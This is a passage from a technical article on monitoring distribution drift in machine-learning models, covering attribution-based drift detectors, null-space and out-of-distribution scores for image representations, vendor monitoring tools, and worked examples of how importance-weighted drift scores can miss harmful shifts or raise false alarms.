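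NDCG, the ranking measure that Amazon uses, did worst overall among the measures that take the model into account. On the census data, it often stopped rising once the new group made up 20% to 40% of the cases. In another experiment, Mougan and colleagues raised both features of a model by one standard deviation. The distribution of the attributions changed, but the order of the features didn't, so a ranking measure would not have detected the shift.

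The result also depends on the model. Decision trees with only one or two levels of splits hardly responded to a new group, while deeper trees responded more. When one new group made up half the data, the AUC ranged from 0.52 to 0.63 across combinations of model and detector. A fixed alarm level of, say, 0.6 would therefore correspond to different amounts of drift for different models.

### From California to Puerto Rico

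In the most realistic experiment, which used census data, Mougan and colleagues trained boosted trees on people in California in 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They compared the model's attributions for held-out Californians from 2014 with those for people in California, five other states and Puerto Rico in 2018. The detector was a logistic regression, trained on half of the data and tested on the other half.

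California's 2018 data differed least from the baseline, and Puerto Rico's differed most. To find the features responsible, the researchers refitted the detector on 1,000 random subsamples for each place and measured how far each coefficient had moved from its values on the 2014 data. For Puerto Rico, the largest shift was in place of birth, at 0.81, compared with 0.014 for California in 2018. This is plausible, because most people in Puerto Rico were born there and few Californians were. Place of birth also had the largest shift for Kansas, Hawaii and Minnesota.

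When the model predicted employment instead, citizenship ranked first for Puerto Rico. Mougan and colleagues take such differences as evidence that the method measures how drift affects a particular model. They are partly right, but the two models also had different inputs. The charts show place of birth only for the income model and citizenship only for the employment model, and the two features carry similar information about Puerto Rico.

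The 2023 preprint and the version published in January 2025 report the same p-values for the correlation experiment, and the thesis repeats the published results. For the income task on the census data, the most unusual place is Kansas in the preprint but Puerto Rico in the published paper. The published paper includes nearly the same statement about Kansas and place of birth as the preprint, but applies it to a model of commuting times, and its chart for that model doesn't include place of birth. This looks like an editing mistake, so the ranking of Kansas and Puerto Rico is uncertain. In both versions, California in 2018 was closest to the baseline.

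These results show where the model's attributions differ from those in California, but finding where the model is less accurate would require comparing its predictions with people's actual incomes.

### Can a linear model's attributions reveal a change in correlation?

Taly and Sato say that a linear model's attributions may not change when the correlation between features does. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which they do change. The two groups reach different answers because they handle absent features differently.

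Let the model be f = b₀ + a·x₁ + b·x₂, where both features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Let d₁ and d₂ be their distances from their means. To compute a Shapley value, one needs the average prediction when only x₁ is fixed, so one must choose values for x₂.

One option is to draw x₂ from all the reference data, whatever the value of x₁. As in the scorecard, the attribution is then the weight times the distance from the mean:

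φ₁ = a·d₁.

The attribution φ₁ depends only on x₁, so if the distribution of x₁ stays the same, the distribution of φ₁ does too, even if the correlation between the inputs changes. Taly and Sato are therefore right about monitors that check one feature at a time. The joint distribution of (φ₁, φ₂) does change, because the pair is a rescaled copy of the inputs, but a logistic regression would not detect this.

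The other option is to draw x₂ only from cases with the same x₁. If the correlation is r, the average of d₂ in those cases is r·d₁. Fixing x₁ first changes the expected prediction by a·d₁ + b·r·d₁, and fixing it second changes it by a·d₁ − a·r·d₂. The average of the two is

φ₁ = a·d₁ + (r/2) × (b·d₁ − a·d₂).

Now the attribution of x₁ also depends on x₂, unless r is zero. In the example by Mougan and colleagues, r is zero in the reference data, so the extra term disappears. It appears in the live data only because they recompute r there. (One of their printed formulas contains an error, but the conclusion is correct.) With a = b = 1 and a live correlation of 0.2, the variance of φ₁ rises from 1 to 1.18. Applicants with the same features would get different attributions from the same model in the reference and live data. The attributions no longer come from one fixed function, so the ordering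 in the earlier proof doesn't apply.

If the team keeps r fixed at its reference value, a change in correlation affects the attributions only if the features were correlated in the reference data. For example, if the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0, the variance of φ₁ rises from 1.31 to 1.63.

| Model | How one fills in the absent feature | Does the distribution of φ₁ change with the correlation? |
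|---|---|---|
| Linear | From all reference cases | No |
| Linear | From similar reference cases, features uncorrelated there | No |
| Linear | From similar reference cases, features correlated there | Yes |
| Linear | From similar live cases | Yes |
| Product x₁x₂ | From all reference cases | Yes |

The last row is the correlation experiment. Taly and Sato agree that attributions can reveal a change in correlation when the model combines the features. The answer therefore depends on whether the model has interactions between features and, if it doesn't, on how the team fills in absent features.

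Mougan and colleagues compared the two ways of filling in absent features on the census data and found practically no difference. For the income model, the detector's AUC for telling California from Puerto Rico was 0.7364 with both. But they used linear models and a linear detector. With linear models, both kinds of attribution are weighted sums of the inputs, and the detector can usually make up for the difference by changing its weights. The result therefore gives little evidence about tests of one attribution at a time, or about models with interactions.

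Explanation shift therefore also adds little for a linear model that uses all its features. The attributions from the first option are the inputs rescaled and offset by constants, so a logistic regression can separate them exactly as well as it separates the inputs. A bank with a linear scorecard could skip the attributions and train the detector on the features the scorecard uses.

### What the detector can't tell

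Mougan and colleagues state that their method can't detect concept shift or predict how much a model's performance will fall. An AUC of 0.74 means the attributions are fairly easy to tell apart, regardless of whether the model's performance has improved, worsened or stayed the same. The researchers tested the method only on tabular data, and leave open whether it would help with images or text.

A team with labels could use attributions to study concept shift. In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues kept the features the same but changed the outcome from x₁²x₂ to x₁x₂², and trained a new model on the new outcomes. Tests found no difference in the distributions of the inputs, the outcomes or the two models' predictions, but the two models' attributions differed. A team with labels could also measure the old model's errors directly, so the attributions would mainly help to explain what had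 changed.

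## How is relevance measured in images and text, where features have no names?

All the measures so far rely on features such as income, which mean the same thing for every applicant. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, none of which has a fixed meaning. The same pixel may belong to a dog's ear in one photo and to the sky in the next, so its average importance over a dataset is not very useful. If the camera moves slightly, nearly every pixel changes, although the photo still shows the same dog. Likewise, the fifth word of a text may be "not" in one review and "the" in another.

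Monitors therefore compare numbers that a neural network computes from the image or text. A typical classifier passes its input through many layers, and the layer before the output produces a list of numbers h, the representation or embedding. The output layer then computes one score per class, the logit:

logits = Wh + b,

where W is a table of weights with one row per class and b is a list of constants. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, h has 2,048 numbers and there are 1,000 classes. Arize's *How To Generate Your Own Embedding* takes the last hidden layer in the same way. For an image it averages over the areas of the picture, and for a text it uses the numbers attached to a special token that stands for the whole text.

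### What the output layer ignores

Some changes in h have no effect on the logits. Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, show this by splitting h into two perpendicular parts, h = r + n. The relevant part r lies in the row space of W, which contains every weighted sum of W's rows. The ignored part n lies in the null space, which contains every vector v for which Wv = 0. Then

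Wh + b = Wr + Wn + b = Wr + b.

However much n changes, every logit stays the same. One can compute the two parts as

r = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wh and n = h − r,

where ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists.

A network that classifies X-rays for pneumonia might have only two numbers in h and a single logit, 0.3h₁ + 0.4h₂. The probability of pneumonia is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). The row space is the line through (3, 4), and the null space is the line through (4, −3), because 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0. An X-ray with h = (7, 1) therefore has r = (3, 4) in the row space and n = (4, −3) in the null space. The table shows two changes to h, both of length 5.

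| Change | New h | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 1) | 2.5 | 92% |
| Add (4, −3) | (11, −2) | 2.5 | 92% |
| Subtract (3, 4) | (4, −3) | 0 | 50% |

A classifier with one logit responds to a single direction, however many numbers h contains. ResNet-50 responds to at most 1,000 directions, so at least 1,048 of the 2,048 directions have no effect on its logits. One more has no effect on the probabilities, because softmax gives the same result when the same amount is added to every logit (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025, *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*). For example, logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 5 and 3.

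### Outputs, the whole representation or the relevant part

A team can look for drift in the outputs, in the whole of h, or in r alone. Because the formula above computes r from Wh, r contains exactly the same information as Wh. In the X-ray example, r is always the logit times (1.2, 1.6). Distances in r weight every direction equally, while distances between logits give more weight to directions that affect the outputs more. A team that wants to weight drift by its effect on the output can therefore skip the projection and compare the logits.

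Some methods keep only part of the row space. A singular value decomposition (SVD) of W sorts the directions of h by how strongly the logits respond to them, and *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) keeps those with the strongest response. In drift monitoring, this can miss drift along a weak direction that is large enough to change the predictions, just as filtering by feature importance can.

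The remaining options are to test the model's outputs or its whole representation. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compared the two on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. For each shift, they drew 200 samples and counted how often each test detected it. They tested the outputs with the black-box test on class probabilities from *Failing Loudly*, and the representations with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares how similar images are within each sample with how similar they are across the two.

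When the share of patients with the disease changed, the output test did better than all the representation tests. When the share of women among the X-ray patients changed, the output test detected less than 5% of shifts, about what would be expected by chance from a test at the 5% level. When the mix of scanners in the mammogram data changed, it detected 25% of shifts with 250 exams, while the representation tests detected at least 80%, except when the representations came from an untrained network.

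The output test's low detection rates are not necessarily failures. If the predictions hardly change when more of the patients are women, the model may be as accurate as before, but detection rates can't show whether it is. Roschewitz and colleagues recommend running both tests and then identifying the kind of shift. They estimate the new share of patients with the disease from the predictions, resample the reference data to match it, and compare the representations again. They attribute the shift to the share of sick patients if the difference disappears, and to a change in the images themselves if it remains.

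Monitoring a model's representation can't match harm exactly. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector responds to changes everywhere, not only where the model is wrong. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for monitoring toxic-comment moderation, defines relevance by what its operators care about. It combines overall drift, drift in a subspace related to harmful content, and signs of risk from the model.

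Monitoring a model's outputs can miss some drift. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a guide to a data-testing library, describes a test for changes in how uncertain a classifier is. The test misses a change in lighting that doesn't affect the classifier's confidence, as well as a new kind of image that the classifier gets wrong with full confidence.

### Unfamiliar inputs and the ignored part

A classifier has to choose among the classes it was trained on. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that was never trained on crabs and confidently labels a picture of one as "clapping". Researchers in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection try to recognise such inputs one at a time, and have repeatedly found that the part of the representation the output layer ignores can help.

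Cook, Zare and Gader (2020), in *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, proposed the score

NuSA = length of r / length of h,

where a low value suggests an outlier. In the X-ray example, adding (4, −3) lowers the score from 0.71 to 0.45, although the network still reports a 92% probability of pneumonia. (They also argue that one can add ignored changes directly to the input image. This isn't true in general, because in a nonlinear network, adding two images doesn't simply add their representations.)

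They included the score in the training of small networks, which learned to recognize some of the ten classes in a set of small photographs. The other classes appeared only as outliers. In 252 tests with five known classes, the score did better than several dedicated outlier detectors but worse than three others, one of which simply measures the distance to the most similar training examples. The paper's training formula is inconsistent with its test, because the formula as printed would lower the ratio for familiar images, while a low ratio in the test indicates an outlier.

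ViM combines the logits with a leftover part of the representation:

1. It finds the directions along which the training representations vary most, and removes them from h. What remains is the residual.
2. It multiplies the length of the residual by a constant, chosen so that on the training data the result is on average as large as the largest logit.
3. It treats the result, v, as the logit of an imaginary extra class and computes that class's softmax probability, e^v / (e^v + sum over real classes of e^logit).

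For an image with logits of 4 and 1, the score is 26% if v is 3 and 72% if v is 5. Wang and colleagues tested ViM on a network trained to recognize the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table shows each score's AUC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

| Score | Uses | Textures | Plants and animals | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Logits | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
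| KL matching | Probabilities | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Residual | Representation | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| ViM | Both | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The residual recognised pictures of textures very well, since they look nothing like the training photos, but it did poorly with unfamiliar species, which differ from known ones in small details. NuSA scored 0.955 on the textures. ViM was clearly ahead of the best earlier method on this network, which averaged 0.87. On a transformer trained on many more classes, ViM's lead narrowed, with scores of 0.962 against 0.960.

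Zöngür and colleagues tested the ignored part more directly. They used an SVD to split ResNet-50's representation into directions that strongly affect the output and directions that affect it weakly or not at all. They then used the same measure in each part to compare images with the training images. "Near" datasets contain objects similar to the training classes, and "far" datasets contain very different images.

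| Part of the representation | AUC, near | AUC, far |
|---|---|---|
| Strong effect on the output | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Whole representation | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Little or no effect | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The part that hardly affects the output was the best of the three on very different ("far") images and the worst on similar ("near") ones. ViM showed the same pattern on these datasets, scoring 0.93 on far images and 0.72 on near ones, against 0.89 and 0.76 for the energy score. Zöngür and colleagues suggest that training pushes all representations towards the directions of known classes, so that even unfamiliar images look familiar in those directions, but hardly affects the other directions. Their final method combines both parts and scored 0.84 on near images and 0.97 on far ones. The part that hardly affects the output did not keep its advantage on every network. On MobileNetV2, a smaller model,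 it averaged only 0.76 alone, against 0.85 for the energy score.

Peng and colleagues studied networks trained on data in which some classes were rare. Representations of the rare classes often varied more within the null space than those of common classes. But a distance based on the whole representation barely beat the energy score on their simplest network (0.857 against 0.851) and did worse on another (0.868 against 0.902). No score based on logits can detect a change in the null space, but how much this matters in practice depends on the network and the images.

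These results are an argument against monitoring only what the model uses. If photos of crabs start to arrive at a classifier with no crab class, it gets every one wrong, and the change may be clear only in the part of the representation that the classifier ignores. But the benchmarks reward a method for telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and the classifier gets every unfamiliar image wrong because the true class isn't among its options. In a hospital, the same part of the representation may change because of a new scanner that doesn't make the model's predictions any worse.

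### Variation is not relevance

ViM's residual comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which sorts directions by how much the data vary along them. PCA does not use W, so the residual is not the null space. Many monitors use PCA to shorten a representation before testing it. For instance, Roschewitz and colleagues kept the first 32 components.

The two ways of sorting can give opposite results. Suppose the X-ray representations have a standard deviation of 5 along (4, −3) and 1 along (3, 4). The first principal component is (4, −3), with 25/26, or 96%, of the variance. A monitor that kept only this component would discard (3, 4), the only direction the network uses.

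Something similar happens in real networks. Zöngür and colleagues looked for the direction in ResNet-50's representation that raises all logits equally and so never changes the probabilities. It aligned most closely with the first principal component, which has the highest variance. When they defined the ignored part as the low-variance components, its detection AUC on far images was 0.72. Moving that direction into the ignored part raised the AUC to 0.91, and using the null space instead of PCA gave 0.92.

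A useful direction can also have low variance. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that answered one yes-or-no question about an easy feature and another about a hard one. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output and the hard one for about 5%, even though the output layer had the same task for both. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) adds that autoencoders trained to minimise squared error may therefore neglect low-variance features.

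### What monitoring tools compute

Arize's monitor uses the Euclidean distance between embeddings, according to its *Embeddings FAQ*. It averages the embeddings in each sample and measures how far the live average is from the reference average. If either change in the first table were applied to every X-ray's representation in the example, the distance would be 5, though only one of the changes affects the predictions. If (3, 4) were added to half of the representations and subtracted from the other half, the distance would be zero, even though the probabilities would change from 92% to 99% for one half and to 50% for the other.

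Fiddler's *Detecting Drift in Multi-Dimensional ML and GenAI Model Data* describes a method that can detect such a split. It sorts the reference embeddings into clusters, initially three to eight, and measures changes in the clusters' shares and in the distances to their centres. Evidently AI's *Embeddings drift parameters*, which documents an older version of the company's software, describes a method that trains a classifier to tell reference embeddings from live ones and raises an alarm if the AUC is above 0.55. An alternative method tests each number in the embedding separately and raises an alarm if more than 20% have drifted. Deepchecks' *Embeddings Drift* also describes training a classifier, after shortening the embeddings with PCA or, by default, the nonlinear method UMAP.

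None of these calculations uses W, so they all treat relevant and ignored directions alike. The user chooses whether they depend on the deployed model at all. Arize and Fiddler accept embeddings from a customer's own network, but both can also generate them, and Arize lists default models for this. If a separate network produces the embeddings, the drift score is the same whichever model the customer has deployed, so it can't be used to judge relevance, though it may detect more changes. Roschewitz and colleagues argue that a classifier's own representation is skewed towards its task, and they recommend networks trained without labels for detecting subtle changes in images.

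Updating a deployed model changes its embeddings. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) handles this by computing the reference and live embeddings with the same current version of the model. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) considers a worse case, in which a company updates the network that produces the embeddings but keeps an old safety classifier on top of it. It simulates such updates with random noise, shifts and rotations. If an update rotated the X-ray embeddings 90 degrees clockwise, (7, 1) would become (1, −7), and the predicted probability of pneumonia for the same image would fall from 92% to 8%.

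### One strange input or a shifted population

Out-of-distribution detection checks inputs one at a time, while drift detection checks a whole sample, and DataEval recommends using both. Ten pictures of crabs among 10,000 live images can change a cumulative distribution by at most 0.001. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on two samples of that size needs a gap of about 0.019, so it would miss them. Conversely, if the share of patients with pneumonia doubles, the population has shifted even though no single X-ray is unusual.

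A score that is bad at filtering single images can still detect drift across a sample. In the tests by Zöngür and colleagues, the ignored part had an AUC of 0.68 on near images. An alarm level that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 76% of the unfamiliar ones, so the score would be a bad filter for single images. But if all 500 images in a live sample came from the new source, an AUC of 0.68 against 500 reference images would be almost ten standard errors above chance. If only 50 did, the AUC would be about 0.52, which could easily be chance.

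IBM's *Embedding drift evaluation metric* covers only generative AI. It trains an autoencoder on reference embeddings that the user supplies, sets a limit on how far a record may deviate, and reports the percentage of live records that exceed it. This percentage rises if people start asking a chatbot about unfamiliar subjects, but it may not change if they only ask more often about one familiar subject and less often about another.

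## When does weighting hide a harmful shift?

A model can go from always right to always wrong without any change in its predictions or attributions. Taly and Sato give an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, that are each 0 or 1. The true outcome is x₁ XOR x₂, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The model predicts x₁. In the training data x₂ is always 0, and in production it is always 1.

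| Data | x₁ | x₂ | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, half the cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training, other half | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Production, half the cases | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Production, other half | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Accuracy falls from 100% to 0%, but there is no prediction drift, because half of the predictions are 0 and half are 1 in both samples. The distribution of x₁ hasn't changed either. Relative to the average prediction of 0.5, the attribution for x₁ is −0.5 in half the cases and +0.5 in the rest, both before and after the shift. The attribution for x₂ is always zero. A detector trained to distinguish old attribution vectors from new ones would therefore have an AUC of 0.5.

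Only x₂ has drifted, and it has drifted as far as it can. Its PSI is infinite because each sample leaves one bin empty. Fiddler avoids this by adding one to every bin, which gives a PSI of about 13.8 with 1,000 cases in each sample. Anything above 0.25 counts as substantial. But shuffling x₂ changes no predictions, so its importance is zero, and so is the product of importance and drift. Fiddler offers this product for finding the features responsible for prediction drift. Here the predictions haven't drifted, so a team would have little reason to look for those features.

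The team could also miss the problem when the outcomes arrive. Half of the outcomes are 1 in both samples, so the average outcome still equals the average prediction. The team would find that every prediction is wrong only by comparing each one with its outcome.

x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ are equal whenever x₂ is 0, so neither better training nor more of the same data would have helped the model learn which is the true rule.

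### A covariate shift that looks like a concept shift

A complete reversal like this must be rare, but a milder version can occur whenever a model ignores something that affects the outcome. Let U stand for the features the model uses and V for those it ignores. By the law of total probability,

P(Y | U = u) = sum over v of P(Y | U = u, V = v) × P(V = v | U = u).

The left side is the risk among cases with the same used features. It averages the risks of the different kinds of case in that group, weighted by how common each kind is. If the mix P(V | U) changes, the average usually changes too, even though P(Y | U, V) stays fixed.

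This is an ordinary covariate shift if you look at all the columns, because the inputs have changed but their relation to the outcome hasn't. Someone who looks only at U would see a concept shift, which is a change in the probability of the outcome given the inputs. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (2020) gives the example of a model that predicts heart disease from features such as obesity, and is trained on the general population but tested on recent smokers in a rehabilitation centre. The relation between obesity and heart disease is different in that group, but it might be the same after also accounting for smoking.

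Some numbers show how large the error can be. Suppose that among cases with U = 1, the probability of the outcome is 0.2 if V = 0 and 0.8 if V = 1. In the reference data 10% of these cases have V = 1, and in the live data 60% do. The true risk is

- 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 in the reference data,
- 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.56 in the live data.

A well-trained model that uses only U predicts 0.26 both times. That amounts to 260 outcomes in 1,000 live cases, but 560 would occur. With a cut-off of 50%, the model classifies every case as "no", and its accuracy in this group falls from 74% to 44%.

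The PSI of V in the group is

(0.6 − 0.1) × ln(0.6/0.1) + (0.4 − 0.9) × ln(0.4/0.9) = 0.90 + 0.41 ≈ 1.30,

and multiplying it by an importance of zero gives zero. A model that did use V would have given it an importance of about 0.11, because shuffling V changes the entry in 18% of the rows and moves the prediction by 0.6 each time. The product would then have been 0.14. So the drift gets a high score if the model already takes V into account, and no score if it doesn't.

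Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, constructed a shift of this kind from real census data. They trained a random forest to predict whether people in West Virginia had a job, and deliberately left out education. The model was right about 70% of people in West Virginia but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Using labels from Maryland, they compared the model's errors in the two states on the kinds of people found in both. A substantial part of the loss remained, so a different mix of the model's features couldn't explain all of it, and it looked like concept shift. When they added education and retrained on West Virginia alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

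Some of that gain may come from having one more useful feature, and Cai and colleagues didn't test any drift monitor. But a plain comparison of education levels would have pointed to the difference between the states, while one weighted by importance to the original model would have given education no weight.

### Why a larger sample doesn't help

A short proof covers every measure that uses only U or the predictions. Let T be whatever the monitor computes for each case, such as a used feature, the prediction, or an attribution relative to fixed reference data. Since the model receives only U, T is a fixed function of U, say T = t(U). For any set A of possible values,

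P(T is in A) = P(U is one of the values for which t(U) is in A).

If P(U) is the same in the reference and live data, the right side is the same in both, and so is the distribution of T. The monitor is then comparing two samples from one distribution, so a test at the 5% level will raise an alarm 5% of the time, regardless of sample size, just as it would if V had not moved. But the model's expected loss depends on P(Y | U), which has changed.

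This proof may not hold for conditional Shapley values, which can give V a nonzero attribution if V is correlated with U. Drift in V may then show up. But the size of that attribution depends on how well V predicts the model's output, and a feature can predict the outcome well without predicting the output at all. The proof also doesn't apply to an image classifier's full representation, since the network receives the whole image and may encode V in a part of the representation that the output layer doesn't use.

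In practice, U will often move a little when V does. Recent smokers probably differ from other people in weight as well as in smoking. A monitor of U might then raise an alarm, but its score has no fixed relation to the damage. For example, if the share of cases with U = 1 rose from 50% to 52% while the true risk for those cases rose from 0.26 to 0.56, the PSI of U would be only 0.002.

Nor does the problem begin only when the weight is exactly zero. Suppose the average outcome is a linear function of the features with coefficients βⱼ, the model's coefficients are bⱼ, and the mean of feature j shifts by δⱼ. The average prediction changes by the sum of bⱼδⱼ and the average outcome by the sum of βⱼδⱼ, so the gap between them grows by

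sum over features of (βⱼ − bⱼ) × δⱼ.

Measures of a feature's effect on the predictions estimate bⱼδⱼ, the part of the change that the model already takes into account. Suppose renting a home adds 1.6 percentage points to the risk of default, but the model has learned only 0.4. If the share of renters rises from 50% to 75%, the average prediction rises by 0.1 points and the default rate by 0.4. The monitor reports the 0.1-point rise but misses the remaining 0.3 points, which are the model's error.

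### When is zero the right weight?

Zero is right if V adds nothing about Y once U is known. Then P(Y | U, V) equals P(Y | U) for every value of V, and since the shares P(V | U) add up to 1, changing them does not change the risk. The unrelated feature in the experiment by Mougan and colleagues meets this condition because they generated the outcome without it.

Shanbhag and colleagues say that drift in a feature need not change the predictions, because the feature may be unimportant to the model. The condition above concerns the outcome rather than the model, and a team with real data doesn't know how the outcome arises. The team can test the condition on labelled reference data by adding V to the model and checking whether the predictions improve, but the test covers only the values of V that occur in that data. In the XOR example, adding x₂ would not improve the predictions because x₂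 never varies in training, so the team would wrongly conclude that it could ignore x₂ in production.

Zero can also be right for an informative feature if only the records have changed. Suppose a fault in the pipeline, rather than a change in the applicants, raised the recorded share of V = 1 from 10% to 60%. The PSI would again be 1.30, but the true risk would still be 0.26, and the model would still be right, whereas one that used V would go wrong. Leest and colleagues argue more generally that estimating a shift's effect on a model requires reproducing the shift on data with known labels, which requires knowing whether the population or the pipeline changed.

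### Why do models ignore useful features?

The simplest reason is that the feature didn't vary in training. The machine-learning platform H2O drops constant columns by default, and its documentation, *ignore_const_cols*, describes them as columns "from which no information can be gained". That is true of the training data, but a column that starts to vary in production, as x₂ does, can give information about the outcome. Dataiku's *How does the AutoML tool automatically select or reject features* describes a similar default, which also rejects long texts, columns that look like identifiers and columns with at least 95% of their values missing. Users can override these defaults. A column that was 96% empty because a bank had just started collecting it might be full a year later.

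Correlation between features is another reason, particularly in models that use the lasso. The lasso is a form of regression that penalizes the size of the coefficients and sets a coefficient to exactly zero if the feature doesn't improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. According to *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022), the lasso tends to choose only one feature from a highly correlated group, effectively at random. Once that feature is in the model, it explains most of what the others could have explained, so an unrelated feature is more likely to enter next.

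*Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) separates groups of features that are real substitutes for one another from groups that only appear to be. One feature is enough to represent a group of real substitutes, but if the correlation is spurious, the lasso loses information by keeping only one. The distinction also matters for monitoring, because two features can be nearly interchangeable in the reference data but not in later data.

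In this example with invented figures, a bank records both the income applicants state and the income it later verifies from payslips. The two nearly always agree in the reference data, so the lasso keeps stated income and drops verified income. Among applicants who state a high income, 5% have a low one. These applicants have a default risk of 10%, against 2% for the rest of the group, so the model predicts the group's average risk of 2.4%. Then brokers start to coach applicants on what to write. The distribution of stated income stays the same, but the share of the group with a low verified income rises to 30%, and the group's risk rises to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4%. Verified income now has a PSI of 0.52 in this group, but the weighted score ignores it because its importance was set to zero when the two incomes nearly always agreed.

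Neural networks can ignore a useful feature even without explicit feature selection, because they tend to rely on whatever is simplest to learn. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always came with a car and a 1 always came with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit. Replacing the photograph didn't change their answers, even when the networks were larger or trained with regularisation. The 2026 paper, which uses a different method to identify a network's most important features, reports that networks generally do use the photographs.

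A feature may also have zero importance because the training set was small, in which case the zero is little evidence about the feature itself. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as minimizing the length of a description of the rule plus the length of a description of the data given the rule. Suppose using an extra feature makes the rule 100 bits longer and shortens the description of the data by 0.01 bits per case. Using the feature reduces the total length only after 10,000 cases. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from simple features to complex ones in the same sequence as an ideal compressor.

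People also deliberately leave out features, even highly predictive ones, for instance because the law forbids their use or collecting them for every applicant costs too much.

### When no recorded feature drifts

Weighting causes a miss only if an unweighted monitor would have detected the shift, and often it wouldn't have. The derivation above also holds if V is something nobody records, such as whether an applicant's employer is about to close. In that case, neither monitor has a column for V to compare.

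*When Shift Happens* (2025) describes how a change in one unobserved variable can appear as covariate shift, label shift and concept shift at once, although nothing has changed among cases with the same value of that variable. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) distinguishes this from a change in how the outcome arises. If the drifting variable influences both a feature and the outcome, the correlation between them can change while the causes of the outcome work as before. A model retrained on the new correlation may be adapting to a temporary change. In the example with U and V, retraining without V would raise the prediction from 0.26 to 0.56, and the prediction would be wrong again if the old mix returned.

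A change in P(Y | U, V) also cannot be detected from the inputs if their distribution stays the same. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) explains that detectors without labels rely on the assumption that the inputs and their relation to the outcome often change together. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise limits such detectors to drift that involves the inputs.

These limits depend on which inputs one includes. Mougan Navarro says that attribution monitoring can't detect concept shift, because pure concept shifts "do not affect the model". Such shifts don't change the model's outputs, but they can ruin its accuracy. For a monitor that relies on attributions, this limit applies as much to x₂ in the XOR example, which may be a column in the company's own database, as to rare changes in how the world works.

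An unweighted monitor that checks features one at a time can also miss joint changes in recorded features. Suppose half of all cases have U = 1. If the share with V = 1 rises from 10% to 60% among them and falls from 60% to 10% among the rest, the PSI of each feature is zero.

### When an important feature drifts and the model stays accurate

Weighting by importance can also flag a harmless shift. Taly and Sato return to the XOR example and let every production case have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The model correctly predicts 1 every time. But x₁ used to be 1 in only half the cases, so its PSI is about 3.4, with 1,000 cases in each sample and one added to every bin. Multiplying this by the importance of x₁, which is 0.5, gives 1.7, compared with zero when the model was always wrong.

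A monitor with DataRobot's default rules would mark this perfectly accurate model as "Failing" because an important feature has drifted, and the model that is always wrong as "At Risk" because only an unimportant feature has drifted. The "At Risk" warning would appear only if the tool tracks x₂. If a team selects a feature by hand and later switches to automatic selection, the tool may drop that feature for not being important enough.

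Taly and Sato list this case as a possible false positive for attribution monitoring. As with the card feature earlier, the average absolute attribution rises only if the baseline is 0, not if it is the average prediction.

We should expect false alarms of this kind from a good model. If the prediction equals the true risk for every value of U, and P(Y | U) stays fixed, the predictions remain correct on average however the mix of cases changes. When more applicants have a card elsewhere, the scorecard's average prediction rises, and if the scorecard is right, the default rate rises by the same amount. In the linear formula, b equals β, so the drift adds nothing to the error even though it has a large effect on the predictions.

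The alarm is justified if the drift brings in kinds of data the model hasn't learned to handle. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on all ages. The shift in age was harmful here, but age's drift score alone could not have distinguished this case from the harmless one.

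Detectors also raise false alarms on real data. In one of the 14 shifts that Nguyen and colleagues studied, the model's accuracy on income data rose by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 existing detectors raised an alarm on practically every batch. One of the 12 was a test on the model's own class probabilities. The researchers also slid artificial data along the boundary between two classes, which moved the points without making them harder to classify. Their own detector rarely raised an alarm when the slide was 0.7 standard deviations, but it raised alarms at 2.1.

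## What do tests on real and simulated data show about misses and false alarms?

In this section, a miss is a fall in the model's performance without an alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm without a fall in performance, even if the data has drifted. To judge whether either has occurred, we need to know whether the inputs changed, whether the model's behaviour (its predictions or attributions) changed, and whether its performance fell. Many studies measure only some of these.

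### When the ranking stays the same

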